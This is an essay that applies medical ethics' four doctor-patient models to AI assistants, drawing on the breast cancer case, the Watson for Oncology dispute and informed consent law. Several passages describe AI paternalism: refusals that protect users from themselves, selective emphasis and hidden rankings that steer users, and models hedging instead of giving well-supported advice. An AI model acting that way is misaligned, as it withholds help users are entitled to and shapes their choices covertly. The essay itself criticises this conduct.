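# Four Models of the Clinician-Patient Relationship Applied to AI Assistants

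## The four clinical models and the case that illustrates them

The four models of the physician-patient relationship, a classification from medical ethics, describe four ways a doctor can take part in a patient's decision about treatment. The doctor can act as a guardian who decides what is best, a supplier of facts, an interpreter who helps the patient work out what he or she wants, or a partner who also argues about what is worth wanting. The American physicians Ezekiel Emanuel and Linda Emanuel proposed the scheme in 1992 in *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship*, after about two decades of dispute over how much control patients should have over their care. A later article on patient-centred medicine, *New Dimensions in Patient–Physician Interaction*, calls it the most widely studied scheme of its kind.

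The scheme suits any adviser who knows more about a subject than the person asking, and such advisers now include AI assistants. People ask these general-purpose conversational systems, which are built on language models, about diagnoses and prescriptions, and also about jobs, marriages and money. In answering such questions, an assistant selects facts and either makes a recommendation or leaves one out. Its designers therefore face a choice that medical writers have debated in relation to doctors since the 1950s.

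### Earlier classifications

The psychiatrists Szasz and Hollender published the first well-known classification in *The Basic Models Of The Doctor Patient Relationship* (1956). They distinguished three models by how much the patient does. In activity-passivity, the doctor acts on a patient who cannot respond, such as someone under anaesthesia or in a coma, and the relationship resembles that of parent and infant. In guidance-cooperation, the doctor tells a conscious patient what to do and the patient obeys, as an adolescent obeys a parent; acute infections are the typical case. In mutual participation, the doctor helps patients to help themselves, and doctor and patient deal with each other as adults.

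Szasz, Knoff and Hollender (1958), in *The Doctor-Patient Relationship and Its Historical Context*, linked these patterns to the medical task and social order of each historical period. They identified activity-passivity in ancient Egypt and medieval Europe. Mutual participation became more common in the United States of their own time, partly because doctors needed patients to help treat chronic diseases such as diabetes and arthritis.

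Grünloh, Myreteg and colleagues (2018) observe in *Why Do They Need to Check Me?* that these three models mainly vary the patient's role, while the Emanuels vary the doctor's. This difference matters when applying the models to software. A competent adult who has typed a question is already taking part, so only the adviser's conduct is left to decide, and a scale of patient activity gives little guidance on that.

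In *Models for Ethical Medicine in a Revolutionary Age* (1972), Robert Veatch, an ethicist at the Hastings Center bioethics institute, shifted attention from activity to moral authority. He described four models and criticised three. In the engineering model, the doctor acts as an applied scientist who presents the facts, leaves every value judgement to the patient and then makes the repair, like a plumber. Veatch thought this impossible because scientists already make value judgements when they choose a significance level or decide which observations matter. He also thought it would be wrong even if possible. In his view, a doctor who sincerely believes that abortion is murder should not perform one simply because a patient requests it.

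In the priestly model the doctor decides for the patient. Veatch's example is a doctor counseling a pregnant woman who has taken thalidomide, a drug that causes birth defects. The doctor tells her that the odds are against a normal baby and that, "speaking as a physician", this is a risk she should not take. Veatch called this mistake a generalization of expertise, because medical training qualifies the doctor to state the odds but gives no special authority on whether they are worth accepting.

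In the collegial model, doctor and patient are friends pursuing a common goal. Veatch found this attractive but mostly unrealistic, because differences of class, ethnicity, income and values leave little ground for assuming common interests. He settled on the contractual model, which he likened to a covenant or a marriage and expressly did not mean in a legalistic sense. Doctor and patient agree on a basic framework that rests on the patient's values. The doctor then makes the many small decisions within that framework without asking each time, and can decline or end the contract for reasons of conscience.

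Hui (2005), in *The centrality of patient-physician relationship to medical professionalism*, wrote that the Emanuels' models are "essentially nothing more than a sophisticated exposition" of Veatch's. Hui equates the paternalistic model with the priestly one, the informative with the engineering one, and the interpretive with the collegial one. The first two pairs do match, and the Emanuels themselves list "priestly" and "engineering" as alternative names. The third match is looser, because Veatch's collegial model requires doctor and patient to share goals, whereas an interpretive doctor only has to understand the patient's. Saint Joseph's University's *Doctor Patient Relationship, Part II* instead likens the interpretive model to Veatch's contractual one, because a doctor who has grasped the patient's values can select tests and treatments that fit them.

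Hui names no equivalent for the deliberative model. No clinician on Veatch's list tries to change a patient's values by argument and then leaves the decision to the patient. So the complaint seems right about half the scheme and overstated about the rest.

### Ideal types and the four questions

The Emanuels describe their models as ideal types, a term from the German sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a scholar constructs an ideal type by deliberately exaggerating one side of a practice to form a consistent picture, which Weber did not expect anyone to find in reality. Actual consultations mix several types. A surgeon may order an X-ray without discussion, list the options for an operation, and then ask how the patient would cope with six weeks off work. This mixing does not refute the classification, which should be judged by whether it helps an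 observer see what the surgeon is doing at each point.

The Emanuels also use their models as regulative ideals, which are standards higher than the legal minimum for doctors to aim at. Each model therefore has two uses, describing what an adviser did and judging what an adviser ought to do. These are easy to confuse, but evidence that doctors (or AI assistants) often behave in a certain way does not show that they should.

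The models differ on what the conversation is for, what the doctor owes the patient, what part the patient's values play, and what it means for a patient to be autonomous, or self-governing.

The four models differ on the purpose of the conversation. A paternalistic doctor wants the patient to receive the treatment that does most for her health. An informative doctor wants her to be able to choose, and then carries out her choice. An interpretive doctor aims to discover what she actually wants, which she may not know when she arrives. A deliberative doctor hopes to settle with her which health-related values are best to pursue in her situation.

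The doctor's obligations accumulate across three of the models. Informative doctors must tell the truth, stay competent in their field and consult others when their own knowledge runs out. Interpretive doctors must also help the patient put her aims in order, at the extreme by understanding her life as a single story. Deliberative doctors must in addition explain why they think some values are more worthy than others. They may discuss only values that affect the illness or its treatment, or are affected by them, and they may persuade the patient but never coerce her. Paternalistic doctors, who are outside this sequence, must also put the patient's interests above their own and seek advice when they need it, but they select the information they give her to encourage her to agree.

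Most of these differences come from what each model assumes about the patient's values. The paternalistic model assumes that doctor and patient share objective standards, so a good clinician can identify the patient's interest with little help from her. The informative model assumes that her values are clear and settled and that she lacks only information. It therefore relies on a fact-value division of labour, in which the expert supplies the facts and the patient alone supplies the values. On the interpretive model, her values are often half-formed and may conflict when she has to apply them. The deliberative model adds that her values can change and that discussion may improve them. A complete list of options may not help a patient who is unsure what she wants, though questions about her life waste her time if she already knows.

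The table rewords the Emanuels' own comparison and adds a row on the purpose of the conversation.

| | Paternalistic | Informative | Interpretive | Deliberative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Get the patient the treatment that best serves her health | Equip the patient to choose, then carry out the choice | Find out what the patient really wants and which treatment fits it | Work out with the patient which health-related values to pursue |
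| Doctor's main duty | Promote her well-being, whatever she currently prefers | Give the relevant facts | Give the facts and help her make sense of her values | Give the facts, explore her values and argue for the better ones |
| Patient's values | Objective, and the same as the doctor's | Settled, and known to her | Unclear or in conflict | Open to change through discussion |
| Autonomy means | Agreeing to what is objectively good | Controlling the decision | Understanding oneself | Developing morally |
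| Doctor resembles | A guardian | A technical expert | A counsellor | A teacher or friend |

Their paper also mentions, but only as an aberration, an instrumental model in which the doctor uses the patient for some outside purpose such as research.

The Emanuels point out that all four models have a place for patient autonomy but differ over what it consists in. People often defend one of the models by saying that it respects autonomy, and what they mean depends on the model. Someone defending the informative model means that it gives the patient control, while someone defending the deliberative model means that it helps her examine her values and perhaps improve them. Both claims can be true, so choosing between the models on this ground requires arguing about which account of autonomy is adequate.

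Later writers have tended to put the models back on a single scale. Hui ranks them by patient autonomy, with the informative model at the top and the paternalistic one at the bottom. The Council of Europe's *Theoretical framework of the doctor-patient relationship*, part of a report on AI in medicine, also describes them as respecting autonomy to varying degrees. Such rankings usually measure autonomy as control over the decision, which is how the informative model defines it. If they measured self-understanding instead, the informative doctor would score poorly, because nothing in the encounter helps a confused patient understand herself.

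The Council of Europe compares the models with the Oviedo Convention, a treaty on human rights in medicine, and finds two of them doubtful. The paternalistic model appears to threaten informed consent, and the deliberative model appears to conflict with the requirement that patients decide without pressure from anyone. On that reading, persuasion and imposition are both doubtful, although a deliberative doctor differs from a paternalistic one mainly in persuading patients rather than imposing decisions on them.

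The ranking has some merit at its lower end. On the paternalistic account, a patient who agrees with the doctor only after the treatment still counts as autonomous, and it is reasonable to doubt that approval after the fact amounts to self-government. But this objection is about whether one account of autonomy is adequate, which is what the Emanuels say the debate should be about.

### The breast cancer case

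The Emanuels illustrate the models with one patient and four imagined speeches. The patient is 43, premenopausal, and has recently found a lump in her breast. Surgery reveals a ductal carcinoma, a cancer of the milk ducts, 3.5 cm across. The tumour is estrogen receptor positive, so estrogen can promote its growth. It has not reached the lymph nodes, and a chest X-ray, a bone scan and liver tests show no sign of it elsewhere. She recently divorced and has gone back to work as a legal aide to support herself.

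She has two decisions to make. The first is whether to have the whole breast removed (a mastectomy) or only the lump (a lumpectomy), with or without radiation therapy afterwards. The second is whether to have chemotherapy against cancer that may spread to the rest of the body. All the figures and recommendations in the speeches reflect the medicine of 1992.

The paternalistic doctor tells her that lumpectomy with radiation is preferable to mastectomy because survival is the same and the cosmetic result is better. The radiation therapist is already on the way to talk to her. The doctor says she should also have chemotherapy, because she is young and "we should not leave any therapeutic possibilities untried". The doctor mentions side effects without naming them and says a few months of hardship are worth the possible extra years. The doctor adds that recent studies suggest a benefit and that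 the National Cancer Institute, the US government's cancer research agency, recommends the treatment. The doctor does not tell her that other studies found no improvement in overall survival or that she could join a clinical trial, and does not ask about her work or her divorce.

The informative doctor gives her the statistics. About 80% of patients survive ten years after either mastectomy or lumpectomy with radiation. After lumpectomy without radiation, the tumour returns in the breast in 30% to 40% of cases. Chemotherapy prolongs life in premenopausal women whose lymph nodes contain cancer, but the evidence for node-negative women is mixed. Individual studies suggest no gain in overall survival, while a comprehensive review of all the studies suggests a gain. The doctor says that she is eligible for trials on this question and offers to enrol her or give her more information if she wants.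 The doctor makes no recommendation and doesn't ask about her life. The doctor also omits the side effects of chemotherapy and the difference in appearance between the two operations, which is odd for someone whose whole duty is to supply the relevant facts. Even a doctor who aims only to inform has to decide which facts are relevant, and that is hard without some idea of what the patient cares about.

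The interpretive doctor covers much of the same information, talks with her about her wishes, and then tells her that she seems torn between further treatment, rebuilding her personal life and keeping her psychological balance. Fighting the cancer matters to her, but the fight has to leave her with a healthy self-image and time outside the hospital. The doctor concludes that radiation fits these priorities and chemotherapy does not, because it would add many months of treatment for a smaller and disputed benefit. The doctor asks "Do I understand you?" and suggests talking again in a few days. The doctor gives no opinion on whether her priorities are good ones, and the summary does not mention a trial.

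The deliberative doctor starts from the same facts and a similar conversation, and agrees that she should have radiation. Because the data on chemotherapy conflict, this doctor recommends that she enter a trial. She would receive excellent care there, since leading experts specify the schedule of visits and tests. The doctor also appeals to altruism. Thousands of women took part in earlier studies, without which doctors would probably still be performing mastectomies on everyone with her disease, and she can now help later patients in the same way. The doctor mentions not being involved in the study, but doesn't discuss the burdens it might place on her, although a trial of chemotherapy could well involve the months of treatment that the interpretive doctor thought she had no room for.

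The four doctors largely agree on how to treat the breast. Three recommend lumpectomy with radiation, and the informative doctor lists it among the options. They disagree about chemotherapy, which the paternalistic doctor recommends and the interpretive doctor advises against. The deliberative doctor recommends that the patient join a trial, and the informative doctor leaves the decision to her. An adviser's model matters most where the facts leave a decision open. Studies had shown that the two ways of treating the breast gave equal survival, so a modest assumption about what most women prefer was enough to choose between them. No such assumption could settle the question of chemotherapy, because its benefit was uncertain and its burden depended on the patient's life, which only she could describe.

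Each model determines how the adviser arrives at a recommendation and what the patient contributes, but not what the recommendation is. Another paternalistic doctor might have judged chemotherapy not worth the hardship, and another patient, asked the same questions by the interpretive doctor, might have turned out to want every treatment available. In the dialogues GPT-4 wrote about this same patient for *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* (Zohny, Allen and colleagues, 2025), the paternalistic doctor recommended a mastectomy. The Emanuels concede that their speeches may look contrived, "even caricatures", without the normal give and take of a consultation.

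### From doctors to AI assistants

The Emanuels close by suggesting that the models also apply outside medicine, to lawyers and clients, clergy and laity, and teachers and students. They think the deliberative model, which they prefer for doctors, also describes at least part of the ideal in these professions. All of these advisers are human professionals, so applying the models to software extends them further.

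*Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (Coghlan, Chia and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Emanuels' paper and describes four roles for a search engine: Customer Servant, Librarian, Journalist and Teacher. A Customer Servant returns only what matches the query as typed. A Librarian uses further evidence, such as clarifying questions or past borrowing, to infer what the searcher wants. The paper loosely compares the Customer Servant with the informative doctor. But the Emanuels' informative doctor must give the patient all the relevant facts, including those she did not know to ask about, so a system that answers only the literal question falls short of that standard.

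Roles also affect what people will accept from a machine. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical chatbot that refuses to talk with a lonely and depressed user about personal matters and points to other resources. This reply may be appropriate from a mathematics tutor or a sales agent, but it looks like a fault in a mental health screener in a wellness app. A general-purpose assistant has no single role, and the same user may want a tutor and, an hour later, a confidant. Its designers therefore cannot infer the right model from a job title, the way a hospital more or less can.

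Each clinical role still has a recognisable counterpart among AI assistants. An assistant in the guardian's role steers the user towards what is best for her and leaves out or plays down the alternatives. It cannot operate or prescribe, so it influences her through what it selects, emphasises and refuses. An assistant in the informative role sets out the options with their risks and uncertainties and recommends nothing. It then does the work the user's choice requires, such as drafting a letter or filling in a form, just as a doctor performs the operation the patient has selected.

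An assistant in the interpretive role needs to know about the user. A family doctor may have learned this over years, but an assistant has the current conversation, the user's answers to its questions, and in some products a stored record of earlier exchanges. It uses these to describe what the user seems to care about, says which option fits, and asks whether the description is right. In the deliberative role, it also argues that some considerations deserve more weight than the user has given them, and leaves the decision to the user. This role carries over to assistants least exactly, because the Emanuels allow doctors to discuss only health-related values, and an assistant that answers questions on any subject has no such limit. A question about work can easily turn into one about family duty or religion.

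Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant whether she should take a job she has been offered. The job pays better than her current one but is in another city. Her father, who lives near her, has early dementia.

An assistant following any of the four models would have to handle this request, which resembles the chemotherapy question more than the surgery question. Part of the request is factual. An assistant can help her compare the salaries after rent and travel, describe how dementia usually progresses, and explain what kinds of care exist for people who live alone. Nobody can tell her some of what she would most like to know, such as how quickly her father will decline. Even with all the facts, she would still have to work out how much a daughter owes a parent, how much a career should count against that, and whether she wants this job or only thinks she should. She does not mention whether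 she has brothers or sisters, how badly she needs the money, or what her father thinks.

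## The paternalistic model: the assistant as guardian

In the paternalistic model, the adviser decides what is best for a person and selects information to persuade the person to agree. In the extreme case Emanuel and Emanuel describe, the doctor simply tells the patient when treatment will begin.

A doctor can select information without saying anything false. In the breast cancer case, the paternalistic doctor says that chemotherapy improves survival without recurrence, but does not mention the studies that found no gain in overall survival. Both findings can be right, because a treatment can delay the return of a tumour without making the patient live longer. But a patient who hears only about recurrence will probably think that the drugs are likely to extend her life. The doctor has picked the measure that favours the treatment, and the patient may not know that there is another.

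### What counts as paternalism

Philosophers use "paternalism" more broadly. Savulescu, Giubilini and colleagues (2024) define it in *Ethics of AI in Medicine* as doing what is in someone's best interests against their expressed preference. They call it hard when the person is competent and informed enough to judge, and soft when they lack the capacity or information to do so. On the account associated with the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, a soft paternalist checks only whether a choice is informed and voluntary and, if so, allows it, however unwise it looks.

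Suppose a user who has not slept for two days asks an AI assistant to write a letter resigning from her job tonight. Asking whether she wants to reread the letter in the morning before sending it would be soft paternalism, while refusing to write it because the job is a good one would be hard paternalism.

The Emanuels' guardian is closer to the hard kind, since nothing suggests that the breast cancer patient is unable to decide. But the doctor never overrides her expressed preference. He or she selects the information she receives and so shapes her preference before she forms it, which might not count as paternalistic under Savulescu and colleagues' wording. The Emanuels' definition is more useful for software, because an assistant can rarely override a user's decision but can easily influence what the user comes to prefer.

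Refusing a request in order to protect other people differs from refusing in order to protect the user. An assistant that declines to explain how to culture a dangerous bacterium is protecting the people the user might infect, and it would have the same reason to refuse even if the answer were good for the user. An assistant that declines to say how long a person can safely fast is usually protecting the user from herself. Some refusals have both aims, such as declining to answer a question about lethal doses of a common medicine. One way to separate the aims is to ask whether the assistant would still refuse if the answer could affect only the user.

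Open persuasion is not paternalistic in the Emanuels' sense either. They illustrate the difference between persuasion and paternalism with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves and gives orders without ever explaining the illness. The other treats free citizens, discusses the illness with patients and their friends, and gives no medicine until the patient agrees. Both want the patient to take the medicine, but the free patient hears the reasons and can answer them.

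### The argument for a guardian

The Emanuels wrote in 1992 that, emergencies aside, even doctors rarely defended the paternalistic model as an ideal. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The expert knows the relevant facts better than the person does.
2. The expert and the person share a standard of what counts as a benefit.
3. The expert acts in the person's interest.
4. The person will later be thankful for the decision.

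All four can hold. Someone with a broken wrist wants it to work again, and a surgeon knows how to fix it, so a long discussion of alternatives would take time and probably change nothing. The argument gets weaker as cases become less like this one.

Doctors know more medicine than most of their patients, but the choice of treatment also depends on facts the patient knows better. A newly divorced legal aide who has just gone back to work knows more than her doctor about how months of chemotherapy would affect her. An assistant can draw on broad medical knowledge, but it knows the user mainly through what she types. She may leave out a medicine she takes because she doesn't think it matters. A doctor could find it in her records, and might also notice that she has lost weight or is short of breath.

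The Emanuels reject the paternalistic model mainly because it assumes that doctor and patient have similar views of what counts as a benefit, an assumption they think is no longer tenable. It holds when one option is better in every way that anyone is likely to care about, as with the wrist, but fails when choosing an option means giving up one good for another. The Emanuels' paternalistic doctor and the one that GPT-4 played for Zohny and colleagues disagreed about the same woman's surgery because one gave weight to appearance and the other to the risk of recurrence, yet each presented their preference as the medically best course.

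The guardian role is harder for an assistant than for a doctor. Doctors and patients usually share at least a rough aim, the patient's health, while people bring an assistant questions about anything. Patients who dislike a doctor's priorities can also look for another doctor. A widely used assistant with a fixed idea of what is good for people would apply it to everyone who asks.

Doctors do not always put the patient's interest above their own, but patients can complain to the bodies that license them. An assistant belongs to a company with its own interests. If it declines to discuss a drug dose, it may be protecting the user or protecting the company from blame, and it may word the refusal the same way in both cases. In *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, Hofmann (2026) quotes a critic who complains that systems calibrated to avoid harm above all else treat voluntary risk-taking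 as illegitimate. People knowingly take risks when, for example, they climb mountains or stop a treatment whose side effects they find worse than the disease.

A patient's later gratitude is weak evidence that the decision was right. A patient who had chemotherapy and is alive ten years later cannot know whether she would have survived without it. People also tend to come to terms with what has happened to them, so she might have been equally thankful for the opposite decision. Doctors see many of their patients again and can learn that some are not thankful, but an assistant often never finds out what the user did.

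Some doctors still defend a limited form of paternalism. In Relias Media's *Paternalism*, Farr Curlin of the University of Chicago agrees that doctors should not treat patients without their consent or without regard to their wishes. But he thinks a good doctor must take responsibility for caring for the patient according to the doctor's own judgement, because sick people need more than a list of options. This is a good reason for doctors to make recommendations openly, but it does not justify leaving out the evidence against those recommendations.

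### How an assistant can act as a guardian

An assistant can withhold an answer, emphasise some facts over others, or rank options without disclosing how.

Withholding is the easiest form of paternalism to notice. If a user asks about combining two medicines and the assistant only tells her to see a doctor, she knows she has no answer and can look elsewhere, though she may lose some time or find a worse source. An assistant that first asks why she wants to know, and answers once it has reason to think she understands the risk, is closer to soft paternalism.

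Selective emphasis is harder to detect. In the passages that Zohny and colleagues print, GPT-4's paternalistic doctor mentions lumpectomy with radiation as "another option" and immediately calls mastectomy the most definitive way to remove all the cancerous tissue. When the patient asks about side effects, the doctor calls those of hormone therapy manageable. The doctor also warns that delaying surgery could allow the cancer to progress. In these passages, the doctor never tells her that survival is the same after either operation, which the Emanuels treated as settled in their 1992 case. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to play this role, so the dialogue shows that a language model can steer a patient fluently when told to, but not how often one does so unprompted.

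The order of options can also influence a choice. Ronald Epstein, a family doctor and professor at the University of Rochester, told Relias Media that patients may be more likely to choose an option because the doctor mentioned it first. He thinks most doctors are paternalistic in such ways without realising it. An assistant cannot avoid this influence completely, because a written answer always has an order. But it can say what the order is based on, such as price or strength of evidence, so the user can ask for a different one.

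Hofmann lists order, defaults and emphasis among the ways AI systems can steer people without their noticing. He collected his examples through an unsystematic literature search, so they show how such steering can happen but not how common it is.

### The dispute over Watson for Oncology

Bioethicists have debated undisclosed rankings in connection with Watson for Oncology, a system that IBM sold to hospitals to help doctors choose cancer treatments. The software took details such as the patient's age, stage of cancer and test results from the medical record, and the doctor checked them. It then sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* points out that this sorting involves value judgements, because chemotherapy regimens may trade length of life against comfort in different ways. The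 colours made the sorting look like a technical result.

Rosalind McDougall, a bioethicist at the University of Melbourne, made the main criticism in *Computer knows best?* (2019). She argued that the ranking followed one fixed and hidden value, a longer life, whatever the individual patient wanted. Nothing about the system encouraged doctors or patients to notice this, so they might mistake the top option for the right answer. She did not think it was enough to bring in the patient's wishes afterwards, because the patient would only be reacting to a list that was already ranked. McDougall called instead for "value-flexible" AI that responds to each patient's values and treatment goals. With such a system, a patient who cared most about time at home could see a different list from one who wanted the longest possible life.

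Savulescu and colleagues accept much of this criticism and call the problem "machine paternalism". They extend the criticism to any system that ranks treatments, because a ranking needs a measure, and a measure such as longevity leaves out other things that may matter to the patient.

*Responsible use of AI and robotics in medicine*, a paper in German for ear, nose and throat specialists, argues that machine paternalism can undermine a patient's autonomy without anyone acting against it, because the value choices are invisible and technically fixed. The Emanuels' paternalistic doctor at least forms a view about what would be good for this patient, whereas a fixed ranking can steer her in the same way without anyone intending it or thinking about her.

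Ezio Di Nucci, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, replied to McDougall in the same journal with *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* He objected that Watson used machine learning and was not AI, so calling it AI exaggerated the threat. This makes little difference to McDougall's argument, since a ranking can steer a patient whatever the software is called. Di Nucci also argued that machine learning could take account of patients' individual values better than overworked oncologists do. McDougall could agree, because her proposal depends on something like this being possible. In her response, *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, she rejected his description of her argument as "technoapocalyptic" and wrote that such systems create both risks and opportunities.

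Di Nucci's better objection is that Watson only gave advice to a doctor, who then made the decision together with the patient. He added that human doctors have always been able to put undue pressure on patients through the way they present options, so the problem is not new. The point about advice is sound, but Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela qualify it in *Ethics of medical AI*. Watson proposed an answer, and doctors could use that answer in many ways, from giving it very little weight to letting it determine the decision. The three also concede that IBM turned a contested goal into the default by choosing disease-free survival (time alive without the cancer returning) as the measure. They worry that companies will favour goals that are easy to express in numbers.

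Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a republished investigation by the medical news site STAT, found that Watson's recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. They taught the system how to treat patients with particular characteristics, but not to base its advice on whether patients had lived or died. The investigation had already cast doubt on the assumption, made in most of this debate, that Watson ranked treatments by survival statistics. STAT's reporters watched the doctors train Watson on bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The doctors had to assign colours even though little evidence favoured any option. One of the lead trainers, Andrew Seidman, defended the result as "a very unapologetic bias" based on long experience.

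According to a later account in the AI Incident Database, an internal IBM document said that only one or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using invented cases. Fortune (2018) cited STAT's report that such documents contained "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". It also reported IBM's reply that this picture was not accurate or timely. The hospital told Advisory Board (2018) that the bad recommendations came from testing and that no patient had received them.

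If STAT was right, McDougall misdescribed the value behind the ranking, but her complaint about hidden values becomes stronger. A doctor can tell a patient that treatments are ranked to favour longer life, but would find it much harder to explain which values shape a ranking based on the combined preferences of a few specialists elsewhere.

This is also a problem for Savulescu and colleagues' remedy. They think McDougall's redesign is unnecessary as long as doctors understand the system's aims and relate them to what matters to the patient. But some of Watson's users did not know whose advice they were getting. The head of thoracic oncology at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida said that staff described it to patients as "a worldwide consultation".

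Comparisons between Watson and local doctors suggest that even experts do not fully share a standard. Agreement was about 33% in an unpublished Danish study and as high as 96% for some cancers in other countries. A study in Thailand found 83% agreement overall and attributed part of the disagreement to local oncologists' preference for guidelines from outside the United States. It counted a match with either a green or an amber option as agreement, so agreement on the best treatment may well have been lower. Some of these differences probably reflect what hospitals can afford and have little to do with values, but they still make it harder to assume that a specialist in New York and a patient in Bangkok want the same things from treatment.

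*Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) proposes testing such systems for value-congruence, which is how well a patient's choice fits what she says matters to her. Researchers already measure this when they study patient decision aids, such as leaflets that compare treatments. The same measure could show whether a ranking draws patients away from their own priorities. It would be less informative about patients who are unsure of their priorities.

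Unlike Watson, AI assistants often give their answers directly to the user, without a doctor present. In those cases, Di Nucci's defence that a clinician makes the decision with the patient does not apply, and no doctor can translate the advice. McDougall's proposal is therefore more attractive for assistants than it was for Watson. Di Nucci worried that including the patient's point of view in the calculation would make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. An assistant can reduce this problem by first giving the evidence on each option, then ranking the options by the user's stated priorities and naming those priorities so that she can correct them.

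### The guardian's answer to the job offer

A guardian would give a confident answer to the woman with a job offer in another city and a father with early dementia. Suppose the assistant decides she should stay and tells her that dementia gets worse, that her father will need familiar people around him, and that she cannot get this time back. It suggests asking her present employer for a raise. It does not compare the two salaries after rent and travel, and it barely mentions the care available to people who live alone. She may well decide to stay after reading this. A different guardian could decide she should go, and write an equally one-sided answer about her career and the danger of resenting her father.

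When a user is deciding whether to move away for her career or stay to care for her father, the assistant knows too little about her family and finances to make the decision for her. Even if she supplied those details, she and the assistant would have no agreed standard for weighing her career against her father's care, and his interests count as well as hers. She might be thankful later, but that wouldn't show the decision was right, because people can come to feel they chose correctly whether they moved or stayed.

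A guardian's concern for her can still improve the answer. Her father may still be able to say what care he wants and give someone legal authority over his affairs, but he could lose that ability. She did not ask about this, but an assistant that cares how things turn out for her would raise it, which also gives her more information for her decision. If she says she will accept tonight without having seen the contract, the assistant can suggest reading it first. If she is tired of weighing the options and asks what it would do, it can recommend one and include the strongest reasons against it.

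## The informative model: the assistant as supplier of facts

In the informative model, the adviser gives a person all the relevant facts, makes no recommendation, and carries out whatever the person chooses. Emanuel and Emanuel also call it the scientific or consumer model. In the extreme case, patients would know all the medical information about their disease and pick the treatment that best serves their values.

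In this model the doctor supplies the facts and the patient supplies the values, which works only if the doctor can describe a treatment without implying that it is worth having. The model also requires the patient's values to stay settled during the illness, since otherwise she would need more than facts to decide. The rule against recommendations further assumes that a doctor's opinion can reduce the patient's control. A patient who hears "I would have the radiation" may agree out of deference, in which case the doctor has made part of the choice.

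Some requests fit these assumptions well. A person choosing between two brands of the same painkiller wants the cheaper one if they work equally well. She needs only the prices and ingredients, and an AI assistant that added its opinion would waste her time.

### The model in law and policy

The informative model owes much of its influence to the law on informed consent. A leading American case is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

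In 1958 Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI clerk-typist, developed severe pain between his shoulder blades. William Spence, a neurosurgeon, suspected a ruptured disc and told him he needed a laminectomy, an operation that removes part of a vertebra. Spence did not mention that about 1% of these operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence told her it was no more serious than any other. The day after surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. Canterbury still needed crutches at the trial nine years later. Spence testified that telling patients about the risk was bad practice because it might put them off surgery they needed.

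Most American courts that had considered the question asked whether doctors in the area customarily disclosed such a risk. The D.C. Circuit rejected that test because it would let the profession decide how much patients may know. The court held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding about treatment. It ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether Spence should have disclosed the risk.

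The Emanuels think informed consent standards of this kind are probably the most forceful endorsement of the informative model. They see the same outlook in living will laws, which let people refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance without first discussing it with a doctor, and in the habit of calling doctors "providers" and patients "consumers".

The *Canterbury* opinion itself supports a weaker position. The D.C. Circuit required doctors to disclose the facts that matter to a patient's decision, which the interpretive and deliberative models also require. It refused to require literally "full" disclosure, since no doctor could discuss every remote risk, and it left the initial selection of risks to the doctor. It also did not require doctors to withhold recommendations, and said that reasonable care may oblige a doctor to advise a patient that another treatment promises more benefit.

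The judges considered requiring doctors to disclose whatever facts the individual patient would find important, but thought doctors could hardly know what those were. They settled for requiring doctors to disclose what a reasonable person would find important, given what the doctor knows or should know about the patient's position. A slight risk of numbness in one finger might not matter to most patients but would matter a great deal to a violinist. Her surgeon may know her occupation from her records, but an assistant usually learns it only by being told or asking.

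### Shared decision making

By the early 1980s some critics found the informative model arid. A US presidential commission on medical ethics instead recommended "shared decision making", in which doctor and patient take part as equals. The Emanuels argue that leading versions of this ideal are still the informative model. They quote the philosopher Dan Brock and the physician Steven Wartman, who wrote in 1990 that doctors contribute medical knowledge while patients contribute knowledge of their own aims and values. They also quote the physician David Eddy, who that same year described a decision as having two steps. The first is to establish from the evidence what each option is likely to do. In the second, where Eddy says doctors are ideally "not in the picture", the patient's preferences determine which option to take.

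The charge fits Eddy better than it fits Brock and Wartman. A doctor who supplies the facts and leaves the values to the patient can still make recommendations. She can tell a patient that lumpectomy with radiation suits her better because the patient has said she wants to keep her breast, which applies the patient's values without adding the doctor's own. Brock and Wartman also titled their paper *When Competent Patients Make Irrational Choices*, and doctors who think a choice can be irrational are unlikely to carry out every choice without comment. But both papers, like the informative model, assume that the patient comes to the consultation knowing what she values.

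### Recommendations, care and impersonality

The Emanuels object that the informative doctor is not allowed to make recommendations. They argue that part of being a good doctor is using the medical facts, experience of similar cases and knowledge of the patient to advise them.

The physicians Timothy Quill and Howard Brody developed this objection in *Physician Recommendations and Patient Autonomy* (1996). They described an "independent choice" model, in which doctors present options and odds but withhold their own experience and recommendations to avoid influencing the patient too much. They argued that this confuses autonomy with independence, because a patient can hear a doctor's opinion, disagree with it and still make her own decision, and she may decide better for having heard it. They proposed an "enhanced autonomy" model, in which doctor and patient exchange ideas, openly negotiate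 their differences, and share power and influence. The doctor recommends a course and may try to persuade the patient, but the patient makes the final choice.

Quill and Brody are right that influence and control can coexist, though this depends on how easily the person can disagree. A frightened patient may not want to contradict her surgeon, but a user can reject an assistant's advice without embarrassment, close the window or ask for the case against it, so a recommendation from software may threaten the user's control less. But an assistant has no past patients to draw on, so although it can report what doctors have written about similar cases, it cannot offer the personal experience that Quill and Brody wanted doctors to share.

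Withholding a recommendation can also mislead when the evidence supports one. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) compared language models' answers with the advice of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel on screening and other preventive care. The answers differed from the panel's advice mainly because they avoided definitive statements. Newer models agreed with the panel much more often. A user who asks about a screening test and receives only a balanced list of considerations may wrongly conclude that experts disagree.

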